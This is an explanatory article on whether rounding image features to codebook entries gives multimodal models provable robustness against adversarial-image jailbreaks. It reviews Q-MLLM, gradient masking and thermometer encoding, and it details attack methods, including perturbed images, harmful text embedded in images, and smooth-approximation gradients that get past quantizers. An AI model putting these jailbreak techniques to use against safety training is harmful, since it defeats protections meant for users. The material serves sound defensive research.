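# Can discretization provide certifiable robustness guarantees for multimodal safety?

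## What would a robustness guarantee for an image-reading model say?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio, as input alongside text. People use such models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and read scanned documents. Accepting images also exposes a model to a new kind of attack, in which small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can lead it to fulfil a request that it would otherwise refuse. The field of adversarial robustness studies such changes and the defences against them.

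Most defences have been tested but not proven to work. A proof might be possible for multimodal models that replace each continuous vector they extract from an image with the nearest entry in a fixed, finite list, because this rounding removes any change too small to alter which entry is nearest. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind as a defence against adversarial images, but its evidence is experimental. The guarantee that rounding could provide depends on where the rounding happens and exactly what one wants to prove.

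### From pixels to words

A typical multimodal model has three parts: an encoder, a projection and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of the robustness research, is a simple example. As *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes, the model pads an image to a square and resizes it to 336×336 pixels. The encoder divides the image into a 24×24 grid of patches and outputs a feature vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. The projection, a small two-layer network, converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives the 576 vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the typed prompt, and generates its answer piece by piece.

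Among newer models, Google's Gemma 3 takes 896×896 images, computes 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each 2×2 block of features into one vector. In all these designs, the vectors that reach the language model depend continuously on the pixels, so a slight change to a pixel changes the vectors slightly. With text, an attacker can swap one word for another but cannot shift a word by a thousandth. Zhao and colleagues see the continuity of image input as a weakness because it lets an attacker compute gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to make a chosen answer more likely, and follow them in many small steps.

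### Where the rounding happens

A discretized model adds a quantizer. The model stores a codebook, a finite list of vectors learned in training, and each vector in the list is a codeword. The quantizer compares a feature vector *h* with every codeword *e*₁, …, *e*_K and picks the nearest:

*k* = argmin_i ‖*h* − *e*_i‖₂

The index *k* is the token for that patch. (Papers on continuous models often call their unrounded vectors "visual tokens" too.) Feature vectors that share a nearest codeword form a cell. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that the output is constant within a cell, but near a boundary even a small shift can change the token. The token therefore stays the same under any shift smaller than the feature vector's margin, which is its distance to the nearest boundary.

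Codebooks usually have thousands of entries. Zhao and colleagues use 16,000 codewords for the 576 patches, plus a separate codebook of 128 for a single vector that summarizes the whole image. *MoMa* (2024) reports that Chameleon, an early discretized model, turns a 512×512 image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Swiss open model that produces the same number of tokens from a codebook of 131,072. A few models store no codebook. The one in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) turns each feature into a string of 64 binary digits, so a proof about nearest codewords would need reworking to apply to it.

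The quantizer's position also varies. Zhao and colleagues put it after the projection and pass the chosen codewords to the language model. In Apertus 1.5, a separate tokenizer converts the image to indices, and the language model looks up its own learned vector for each index, just as it does for a word. The difference hardly matters for a proof, because in both designs the image affects the answer only through the list of indices. If an attacker alters the image without changing any index, the language model receives the same input.

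The guarantee would fail if image features could also reach the language model without passing through the quantizer. Qwen3-VL, a continuous model, adds features from three levels of its encoder directly to the first three layers of its language model. Quantizing only the final features of such a model would leave these added features continuous.

The list of indices can take only finitely many values, but there are too many to check one by one. With 576 tokens from 16,000 codewords, the number of combinations is more than 2,400 digits long. The tokens also depend on how the computer does its arithmetic, so a proof about them has to hold for the arithmetic the model actually uses. Xu and colleagues found that running their tokenizer in a lower-precision number format would flip 7% of the codes even without an attacker, so they rejected the format.

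### Three threats and a budget

Attackers use images against a model's safety training in three main ways:

- **A perturbed image beside a harmful request.** The attacker adds optimized noise to an innocent picture and sends it with a typed request that the model would normally refuse.
- **A harmful image.** The picture itself shows, say, weapons or gore, and the typed prompt is an innocent one, such as a request for a description.
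- **Harmful text drawn inside an image.** The attacker writes the forbidden request into the picture, where safety training on typed text may not catch it.

Only the perturbed image has a natural definition of a small change, because it has a harmless original and we can measure how far the attacker has moved from it. A photograph of a bloody scene has no such original. Proving that small changes to the photograph don't affect the model's response would show that the response is consistent, but it could still be unsafe.

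The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make. If *x* is the original image and *x* + δ the altered one, the budget is a number ε with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Its meaning depends on the norm, which is the way of measuring the size of δ. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists several common norms. The two that matter most for images are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

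The same number means very different things in the two norms. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight steps. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If all of them change by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2.

On a 336×336 image, the size that LLaVA-1.5 takes, the figure is about 18.3.

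In the other direction, a proof of robustness up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 on a 224×224 image covers an attacker who changes one value by half its full range. If the attacker changes every value, the proof covers changes of only up to 0.5/388 each, about a third of a single step out of 255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attack tokenizers at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while many certificates use ℓ2, so comparing an attack paper with a certification paper often requires converting between the two norms.

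### Tests and proofs

Zhao and colleagues report a 100% defence rate against ImgJP, a gradient-based attack, on a set of 520 harmful prompts. Xu and colleagues tried to smuggle instructions into Apertus 1.5 as text in images, including white text on a white background, and observed no compliance. Both results show empirical robustness, meaning that the attacks the researchers tried failed. A certificate is a proof that no input within the budget succeeds, including inputs nobody has thought of. A single successful attack within the budget would refute that claim, but researchers cannot prove it by accumulating failed attacks.

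In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured both certified robustness and robustness to actual attacks on the same encoders. One was a version of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, with extra denoising components. They required the feature vector of an attacked image to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original, so it could turn by no more than 60 degrees. They could certify this for 37.2% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but for only 0.8% at 0.75. Yet none of their attacks at a budget of 0.5 broke the property on any image, and at a budget of 2 their stronger attack still failed on 98%. Some of that gap is probably real robustness that the proof technique cannot certify, and some may be due to attacks that nobody has found.

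Their results at a budget of 8 show why the difference matters. A standard attack left 79.8% of the images intact, which on its own would have suggested that the encoder was fairly robust. A stronger attack with the same budget and the same access to the encoder left 5.4% intact.

Papers on certification often report two figures. The certified radius at a given input is the largest budget for which the certificate holds there. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest successful attack, and any known successful attack gives an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which both the model is right and the certificate holds at a stated budget. It falls as the budget grows, so it means little without the budget and norm.

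In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed certified accuracy for a filter that flags unsafe combinations of image and text. Certified accuracy was 38% with an ℓ2 image budget of 0.5 and three attacker-chosen text tokens at the end of the prompt. With five or more such tokens, it was close to zero even for an almost unaltered image.

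A certificate applies to one input, and a deployed model has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If a certificate of radius *r* holds around the received image, and the unaltered original lies within *r* of it, then the original would have produced the same result, so the alteration had no effect on it.

### What one might certify

The definitions so far don't specify which property the proof should guarantee. Four matter here, listed from least to most relevant to safety: the tokens stay the same, the model's internal state changes by only a bounded amount, the answer stays the same, and the output is not harmful.

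Unchanged tokens are the natural guarantee to seek from a discretized model, and in one sense the most demanding. If every token stays the same, the answer does too, provided that the prompt is fixed and the model generates its answer without randomness. But the answer can stay the same even when tokens change. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked image classifiers that use 128 tokens per picture, and even the failed attacks changed about 125 of them on average. Token stability also doesn't show that the original answer was acceptable, only that the altered image gets the same answer.

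A bound on the internal state, such as the 60-degree limit of Xia and colleagues, still allows some movement. It guarantees something about behaviour only if one can work out what the rest of the model does with a slightly displaced vector. Xia and colleagues do this for systems whose last step is simple, for instance picking the caption whose vector lies closest to the image's, by deriving a formula for how far the image can move before the system picks a different caption. There is no such formula for a language model that writes free text.

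Certifying the answer itself avoids that difficulty but raises another, because two answers can have the same meaning in different words. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that treating every possible string as a separate answer creates so many categories that the certificate becomes useless. They suggest using a second language model to group answers with the same meaning, or restricting the output to a short list of actions, which is realistic for a robot.

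Safety requires that the output not be harmful, so the tokens, the internal state and the wording may all change as long as the response stays harmless. Seferis and colleagues pass each response to a harm judge, a model that labels it harmful or harmless, and certify a radius within which the label stays "harmless". Any mistakes the judge makes carry over to the guarantee.

Their proof also holds the typed prompt fixed while the image varies. Delattre and colleagues show why that matters with memes whose image and text are each safe alone but unsafe together. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the text do not, in general, combine into a guarantee against an attacker who changes both.

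## Does blocking gradients make a discretized model safe?

Zhao and colleagues attribute their model's resistance to perturbed images mainly to how rounding affects gradients. The usual attacks stop making progress without a useful gradient, but attackers can search for a harmful image in other ways. An earlier defence that also relied on rounding failed once researchers found a way around the missing gradients.

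### What rounding does to a gradient

A gradient attack adjusts the pixels step by step to lower a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to giving the answer the attacker wants. In a discretized model, the gradient calculation has to pass through the quantizer. If *x* is the image, *h* a feature vector, *q* the codeword that replaces it and *L* the loss, the chain rule gives the contribution of that feature vector as

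∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂q · ∂q/∂h · ∂h/∂x.

Inside a cell the codeword stays the same, so the middle factor is zero and so is the whole product. The derivative doesn't exist on a boundary between cells, but boundaries have no volume, so an attacker will almost never land exactly on one. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attack has no direction to follow.

A function can have a zero derivative almost everywhere and still change value. Rounding to the nearest whole number has zero slope at both 0.4 and 0.6, yet it turns 0.4 into 0 and 0.6 into 1. If the derivative were zero at every point of an interval, the function would be constant there, but a single exception allows a jump. The quantizer jumps only at the boundaries. An image just past one of them may produce different tokens and a harmful answer, even though no gradient pointed towards it.

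Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides useful gradients from attackers, but the images they are looking for may still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They call gradients "shattered" when an operation such as rounding makes them missing or wrong. Random changes to the input and very long chains of computation can also spoil gradients.

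Developers of a discretized model face the same obstacle, because training also depends on gradients. They usually solve it with the straight-through estimator. The model still rounds when it computes its output, but the gradient calculation treats the quantizer as if it left its input unchanged. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say image tokenizers learn their encoders and codebooks this way, and Zhao and colleagues also use a gradient approximation to train theirs. An attacker with full access to such a model can use the same method.

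### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., ICLR 2018) proposed rounding an image's colour values before they enter the network. The method replaces each value *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with *l* binary digits, where digit *k* is 1 if *x* > *k*/*l* and 0 otherwise. The 1s fill up from one end, like a thermometer, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, gives 0.72 and 0.75 as an example of two values that get the same code, which erases the difference between them. But 0.69 and 0.71 get different codes, although they are closer together. If colour values are spread evenly, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is enough to push more than half of them across a threshold between two of the ten levels. An attacker therefore still has many ways to change what the network receives.

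Buckman and colleagues tested the encoding on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network to classify attacked images correctly. Accuracy under the strongest attack then known rose from a previous best of 50.00% to 79.16%. Besides using existing attacks, they built one specifically for discrete inputs.

Athalye and colleagues found a stronger attack on the same defence. They replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but kept the real rounding when computing the network's output. Each gradient was slightly wrong, but the errors mattered little over many steps. On a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training, Buckman's attack had left accuracy at 50% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% with the same budget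 and to 1% with half of it.

Adding adversarial training helped less than it had seemed to. Athalye and colleagues reproduced about 80% accuracy against the original attack, but their own attack reduced it to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The encoding therefore made the network easier to attack. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

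In the original results, Buckman and colleagues' attack with full access to the encoded network left its accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images they had computed on a different network lowered it to 67%. Full access can only help an attacker, who is free to ignore it, so the full-access attack must have been getting stuck.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine unproven defences from that conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Another form of rounding, which stores each colour value with fewer bits, was among the methods that failed. The researchers left out two other defences because those came with proofs.

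### The evidence for Q-MLLM

Zhao and colleagues presented Q-MLLM at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. It is based on the design of LLaVA-1.5, with the same CLIP encoder and a language model from the Llama family. It has two codebooks, but only the larger one, with 16,000 entries, supplies codewords to the language model. A filter that refuses harmful pictures uses the other, which has 128 entries.

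Zhao and colleagues first trained the projection and the codebooks on about 558,000 captioned images, keeping the encoder and language model fixed. They then froze the image side and trained the language model on about 665,000 conversations about images, so that it learned to work with rounded features. With the quantizer, a query takes 1.18 seconds, only slightly longer than the 1.13 seconds for LLaVA-1.5.

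Two of their tests use perturbed images. ImgJP optimizes an image so that the model begins to agree to one of the 520 harmful requests. VAA, which they ran on 40 requests, optimizes image noise to make toxic text more likely. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model avoided a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are ordinary continuous models, and CAT is a defence that trains the language model against attacks.

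| Model | ImgJP, budget 8/255 | ImgJP, 16/255 | ImgJP, unlimited | VAA, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 26.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70.4 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| CAT | 99.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 95.0 |
| Q-MLLM (7B) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |

The often-quoted average of 98.4% also includes two attacks that put harmful content into the picture, as text or as a generated scene. Q-MLLM resisted those 96.6% and 96.5% of the time. The average counts ImgJP three times, once per budget. Counting each of the four attacks once gives 97.7%, still higher than for any other defence in the comparison.

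The VAA score of 97.5% means 39 successes out of 40. The one failure was on a request for a tweet defending a racist use of crime statistics, which the model also complied with when there was no image. Zhao and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the language model's safety training. After they edited the model to refuse that request, the score rose to 100%. On VAA, the optimized images therefore achieved nothing that the text alone didn't. That could mean the defence is very strong or the attack wasn't working.

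Zhao and colleagues explain the results by saying that a "stop-gradient operation" at the quantizer blocks the gradients an attacker needs. They add that rounding absorbs small perturbations and introduces errors that drown out carefully tuned ones. Absorbing small changes could be the basis for a proof of robustness, but they don't measure how large a change the quantizer's cells can absorb.

### Was the attack stuck?

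Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence may be masking gradients, and Q-MLLM shows two of them. Attacks that can change the image without limit still fall short of 100% success, and allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful. For an image classifier, these signs are close to conclusive. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so a working attack should always succeed.

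The argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. The attacker needs an image that makes the model comply with a particular typed request, and such an image may not exist. A model that ignored its image input when deciding whether to refuse would withstand unlimited changes to the pixels without masking gradients. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, continuous models in the table with no quantizer to block gradients, resisted the unlimited ImgJP attack on 26.2% and 57.3% of requests, respectively. The failure of an unlimited attack on Q-MLLM is therefore only a reason to test further.

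For one harmful request, Zhao and colleagues plotted the attack's loss over 2,000 steps. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell steadily. On Q-MLLM, with a step size of 1/255, it fell for about 250 steps and then stayed flat. A step size of 4/255 produced larger changes, and the loss took about 500 steps to settle. With a step size of 0.5/255, the loss hardly moved and settled at a much higher value. Their explanation is that small steps rarely move a feature vector out of its cell, while larger ones sometimes move it to another codeword.

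These curves show that the attack with the smallest steps was getting stuck. The model and the permitted images were the same in every run, yet attacks with longer steps found images with a lower loss that the smallest-step attack had missed. The curves can't show whether any permitted image has a loss low enough to produce a harmful answer.

The early part of the curve is also puzzling, because the loss fell for 250 steps. If the quantizer had blocked the gradient completely, the attack would have had no direction in which to move the pixels. Some signal seems to have reached them, and the paper doesn't identify its source. The gradient approximation from training may still have been active during the attack, though someone would have to check the code to confirm this. If so, the test was harder than the paper's explanation implies, and Q-MLLM's results are more impressive.

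Resolving this requires an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues consider it necessary for anyone proposing a defence to attempt one. Such an attack would also fit Zhao and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and gradients. But their paper reports no attack designed to get around the quantizer, either in the main experiments or in the appendices. The appendices cover harmful requests without images, further benchmarks, and a version of the defence built on another model, InstructBLIP, which also scored 100% against ImgJP. No later paper appears to have tried an adaptive attack on Q-MLLM either.

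Zhao and colleagues do acknowledge that they "cannot provide guarantees" against random search, in which the attacker tries many changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the objective is complex, the model is large, and the attacker has only 16,000 patch codewords to work with. The last reason isn't very convincing, because text vocabularies are also limited to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and an attacker can combine the codewords freely across 576 positions, as long as real pixels can produce the combination.

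### Attacks on other discretized models

The closest test of an adaptive jailbreak used Chameleon, a discretized model. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks as smooth approximations of its quantizer, so that gradients could flow from the answer back to the pixels. They placed no limit on how much the image could change and tested 80 harmful requests. Without an attack, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 2.5% of them unsafely.

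The paper reports success rates of 70% and 71.3% for two versions of the attack, measured with the imitation in place of the quantizer. When Rando and colleagues put the real quantizer back, one version succeeded on 38 of the 80 requests (47.5%) and the other on none. The lower figures are the relevant ones for judging discretization as a defence. They show that rounding made the attack harder, but also that gradients can find images that jailbreak a discretized model.

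Rando and colleagues also showed that such an attack can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. As they varied a single setting of the better version, its success rate against the real quantizer rose from 0% to 47.5% and then fell back to 0%. If they had tried only the wrong values, Chameleon would have appeared immune. However, the images they made for the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon model never worked on the 30-billion-parameter one.

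Bhagwatkar and colleagues (February 2026) used much smaller changes and tested whether the model still gives correct answers. One of their tokenizers was UniTok, which uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each. When paired with a text encoder to classify images, it is 67.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of everyday object recognition. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, its accuracy fell to 0%. Accuracy also fell from 99.2% to 0% on Imagenette, an easier test with ten simple ImageNet classes.

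These tests used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with a straight-through estimator to handle the rounding. They also included an attack that needs only the tokenizer's encoder, not the correct label or the rest of the system. It pushes the feature vectors, before they are rounded, as far as possible from their original positions. This attack also reduced UniTok's ImageNet accuracy to 0% at 2/255.

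A multimodal model built from UniTok and Llama 2 did only slightly better. Its average score on three sets of questions about images fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at 2/255, and to 6.4% at 4/255. In some examples with full access to the model, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also made it produce a caption they had chosen in advance. The model captioned an almost invisibly altered photograph of a pedestrian at a crossing with an instruction to transfer money to a bank account.

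These results don't directly refute Q-MLLM. UniTok's encoder and codebooks were trained together on over a billion captioned images, whereas Q-MLLM adds one patch codebook to a fixed CLIP encoder, so the two models' cells may have very different sizes relative to how far an attack can move the features. The attacks also have different goals. An attacker can spoil an answer about a photograph in many ways, but a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal and produce a harmful response to a specific request. Forcing the model to output a chosen caption is closer to a jailbreak, since the attacker dictates the words, but the model had no reason to refuse to write a caption. The tokenizer study does rule out the general argument that a model is robust to gradient attacks because its image input is discrete.

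### Making the encoder steadier

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy without changing the quantizer. They used a form of adversarial training that needs no labels. For each training image, they searched for the perturbation that moved the feature vectors furthest, then adjusted the encoder to bring those vectors back to where the original encoder had put them for the clean image. In symbols, they minimized

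max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ,orig(x)‖²,

averaged over the training images, where *h*ᵢ is the feature vector at position *i* from the encoder in training and *h*ᵢ,orig is the one from the original encoder. The codebooks and the language model stayed as they were. The table shows the average question-answering score for different training budgets ε.

| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
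|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Fine-tuned at 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuned at 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuned at 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuned at 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

Fine-tuning at 8/255 raised the score under attack from 10.0% to 47.1%, but lowered the score on unaltered images by almost eight points. Training with larger budgets lowered that score further and hardly improved the score under attack. Because the codebooks stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the encoder, whose feature vectors now moved less when an attacker changed the pixels. Before fine-tuning, rounding offered little protection because the encoder let tiny changes in the image become large changes in the features.

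The improved scores are still empirical, and a better attack could lower them, as happened to the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues attack through the quantizer with approximate gradients, which avoids the specific mistake that Athalye and colleagues exposed.

### Text is already discrete

Discrete input is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. Language models without image input receive typed text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, yet people regularly jailbreak them through that text. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, treats manipulated text prompts as one category of attack on multimodal models too. Some attackers write persuasive prompts by hand. Others automate the search, using gradients inside the model to roughly estimate which token changes might help and then running the model to test them.

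Rando and colleagues ran an automated text attack of this kind on the same 80 requests, and it succeeded on 63.8% of them by adding 20 text tokens and no image. They conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks, but that comparison uses the success rates with the imitation quantizer. With the real quantizer, the better image attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests, so Chameleon's discrete text channel was more vulnerable than its image channel.

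Discreteness can still increase the computation an attack needs. Rando and colleagues estimate that the text attack needed about three times as much computation as the image attack that could follow smooth gradients. Athalye and colleagues argue that this doesn't count as robustness, and that if two defences fail equally often, one that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust than the other. That is the right standard for a certificate, which has to hold however long the attacker searches. Slowing attacks may still be useful to a company trying to discourage casual misuse.

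## What does rounding to the nearest codeword prove?

Rounding proves that shifting a feature vector by less than the margin changes neither the token nor anything the model computes from it, whatever method the attacker uses. Extending this guarantee from feature vectors to images requires a limit on how far a change in the pixels can move the features, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

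### The distance to the boundary

Let *h* be a feature vector, *a* its nearest codeword and *b* any other codeword. The token can change from *a* to *b* only if *h* moves to a point at least as close to *b*. The quantity to watch is therefore

*g*(*h*) = ‖*h* − *b*‖² − ‖*h* − *a*‖²,

which is positive as long as *a* is closer. When we expand the squares, the two ‖*h*‖² terms cancel and leave

*g*(*h*) = 2*h*·(*a* − *b*) + ‖*b*‖² − ‖*a*‖².

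This is linear in *h*, so the boundary where *g* = 0 is flat. It crosses the line from *a* to *b* at a right angle at the midpoint.

Now suppose an attack shifts *h* by a vector *d*. Then *g* changes by 2*d*·(*a* − *b*). The worst case is a shift pointing straight from *a* towards *b*, which lowers *g* by 2‖*d*‖‖*a* − *b*‖. So *g* stays positive as long as

‖*d*‖ < (‖*h* − *b*‖² − ‖*h* − *a*‖²) / (2‖*a* − *b*‖).

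The right-hand side is the distance from *h* to the boundary with *b*, and the margin is the smallest such distance over all *b*. This limit is exact, because a slightly longer shift toward the nearest boundary changes the token.

For a small example, take three codewords in two dimensions, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the feature vector *h* = (0.6, 0.2). The squared distances from *h* are 0.4, 2.0 and 3.6, so the nearest codeword is (0, 0). The distances to its two boundaries are

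(2.0 − 0.4) / (2 × 2) = 0.4 and (3.6 − 0.4) / (2 × 2) = 0.8,

and the margin is 0.4. A sketch confirms this, since the boundaries are the vertical line at 1 and the horizontal line at 1.

Finding the margin requires checking every codeword *b* other than *a*. The second-nearest codeword to *h* may not be the one that sets the margin, because the formula also depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. Checking them all adds little computation, since the model already computes the distance from *h* to every codeword, and a developer can compute the distances between codewords once, in advance.

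*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the same formula for classifiers that give an image the label of the closest stored example. Several examples can share a label, so crossing the boundary between two examples may not change the label, and finding the exact distance to a wrong label can require solving an optimization problem. The distance to a different token is easier to compute because each codeword has its own token. *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies a similar margin argument to networks that process graphs.

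Certifying a whole image is much harder than certifying one token, because every token has to stay the same. With 576 patches, a single feature vector too close to a boundary is enough to lose the guarantee. If each patch independently had a 1% chance of being too close, only about 0.3% of images could be certified. Neighbouring patches aren't independent, so the real share would differ.

### A simpler and weaker bound

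A quicker calculation uses only the two smallest distances. A shift of length ‖*d*‖ can take *h* at most that much further from *a* and bring it at most that much closer to *b*. If *b* is the second-nearest codeword, the token therefore can't change while

‖*d*‖ < (‖*h* − *b*‖ − ‖*h* − *a*‖) / 2.

In the example, the two distances are about 0.632 and 1.414. Half the gap between them is about 0.39, slightly less than the true margin of 0.4.

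Factoring the difference of squares in the exact formula shows why the half-gap can never be larger:

distance to boundary = half-gap × (‖*h* − *a*‖ + ‖*h* − *b*‖) / ‖*a* − *b*‖.

The fraction is at least 1, because going from *a* to *b* through *h* can't be shorter than going directly. It equals 1 only when *h* lies on the straight line between the two codewords, since that is the only place where a single shift can move *h* directly away from *a* and directly towards *b*.

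The two results are close in the example because *h* lies almost on that line. If we move *h* down to (0.6, −5), it is still 0.4 from the boundary, but its distances to the two codewords are now 5.04 and 5.19, and the half-gap falls to 0.08. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point can lie off the line in many directions, so the shortcut may miss most of the margin.

The argument needs only the triangle inequality, so it also works for non-Euclidean distances, as Voráček and Hein prove. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rely on it in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, where the codewords are colours and the quantizer rounds each pixel.

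### The jump

Outside the margin, rounding can magnify small differences. In the example, the quantizer sends (0.999, 0) to (0, 0) and (1.001, 0) to (2, 0), which turns a difference of 0.002 into one of 2, a thousand times larger. An arbitrarily small change across the boundary between codewords *a* and *b* moves the output by ‖*a* − *b*‖, so the magnification has no upper limit and the quantizer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

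Any quantizer that maps a connected feature space to more than one codeword must jump from one codeword to another somewhere in that space, because a continuous function on such a space that takes only finitely many values is constant.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured the effect in *Defensive Quantization*, on image classifiers that round their internal values to save computation. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and compared the values after the first layer with those for the clean images. Rounding to eight levels brought the two sets of values closer together at small budgets but pushed them further apart above about 3/255.

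The later layers magnified the disturbance, so the harm to the whole network was larger. Under a simple one-step attack at 8/255, accuracy was 39.3% without rounding, 30.2% with 32 levels and 14.1% with eight. On clean images, rounding to eight levels lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. These classifiers round each number separately, at many layers, so the figures don't apply to a codebook, but the cause is the same, a disturbance that had grown larger than the cells.

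### How far can a codeword move?

Rounding replaces a feature vector *h* with its nearest codeword, *Q*(*h*). If an attack moves *h* to *h*′, three bounds limit the distance between *Q*(*h*) and *Q*(*h*′). In the table, ρ is the largest rounding error, the greatest distance between any feature vector and its codeword, and *D* is the diameter of the codebook, the greatest distance between any two codewords.

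| Bound | Movement after rounding | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | ‖*h*′ − *h*‖ is less than the margin of *h* |
| Rounding error | at most ‖*h*′ − *h*‖ + 2ρ | No rounding error exceeds ρ |
| Diameter | at most *D* | None |

The rounding-error bound follows from applying the triangle inequality to the path from *Q*(*h*) to *h* to *h*′ to *Q*(*h*′). The first and last distances are rounding errors, and the middle one is the movement before rounding. The bound requires the features to stay within a limited region, because the outermost cells of a codebook are unbounded and rounding errors there can be arbitrarily large. Without such a limit, *Q*(*h*′) is still at least as close to *h*′ as *Q*(*h*) is, which gives a bound of 2‖*h*′ − *h*‖ + 2‖*h* − *Q*(*h*)‖. This bound involves only the rounding error at the original feature.

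Which bound is useful depends on how fine the codebook is. Suppose the codewords fill a 10 × 10 square at a spacing of 0.1, so that ρ is about 0.07 and *D* is about 14.1. A shift of 0.01 leaves many features in their cells, and the margin bound is then zero. A shift of 1 exceeds every margin inside the square, but the rounding-error bound still limits the codeword's movement to 1.14, far less than the diameter. With the three codewords of the earlier example, *D* is 2.83. Even if the features stay inside the triangle between them, ρ is 1.41, so 2ρ alone equals the diameter and the rounding-error bound is no tighter than the diameter.

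Against small changes, only the margin bound offers something a continuous model lacks. The rounding-error bound is always larger than the movement before rounding, so at best it shows that fine rounding adds little to that movement. The diameter bound helps when an attacker could otherwise push features very far, but it is loose because it allows for the attacker choosing any codeword in the list. It is looser still for a whole image, because if all 576 codewords move, their combined Euclidean movement can reach √576 × *D*, or 24 diameters.

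All these distances are between codewords, but in models such as Apertus 1.5 the language model looks up its own vector for each index, and two neighbouring codewords may correspond to vectors that are far apart. The margin bound still holds, because an unchanged index retrieves an unchanged vector. The rounding-error bound does not apply to these vectors, and the diameter must be recomputed from the language model's own table.

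### Spacing costs information

A feature that sits exactly on a codeword has a margin of half the distance to the nearest other codeword, so spreading the codewords out makes larger margins possible. But with fewer, more widely spaced codewords, each one represents a wider variety of features, which the model can no longer distinguish. Chen and colleagues call these two competing requirements separability and representativity.

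They tested colour codebooks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, choosing colours that were common in the images and far enough apart. The table shows accuracy after they retrained the classifiers on rounded images. The ℓ∞ perturbation limit was 2/255 for the ordinary network and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one.

| Colours in codebook | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
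|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 46.7% | 68.3% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 43.4% | 81.0% | 43.8% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 37.1% | 84.8% | 43.8% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 20.5% | 86.8% | 46.6% |
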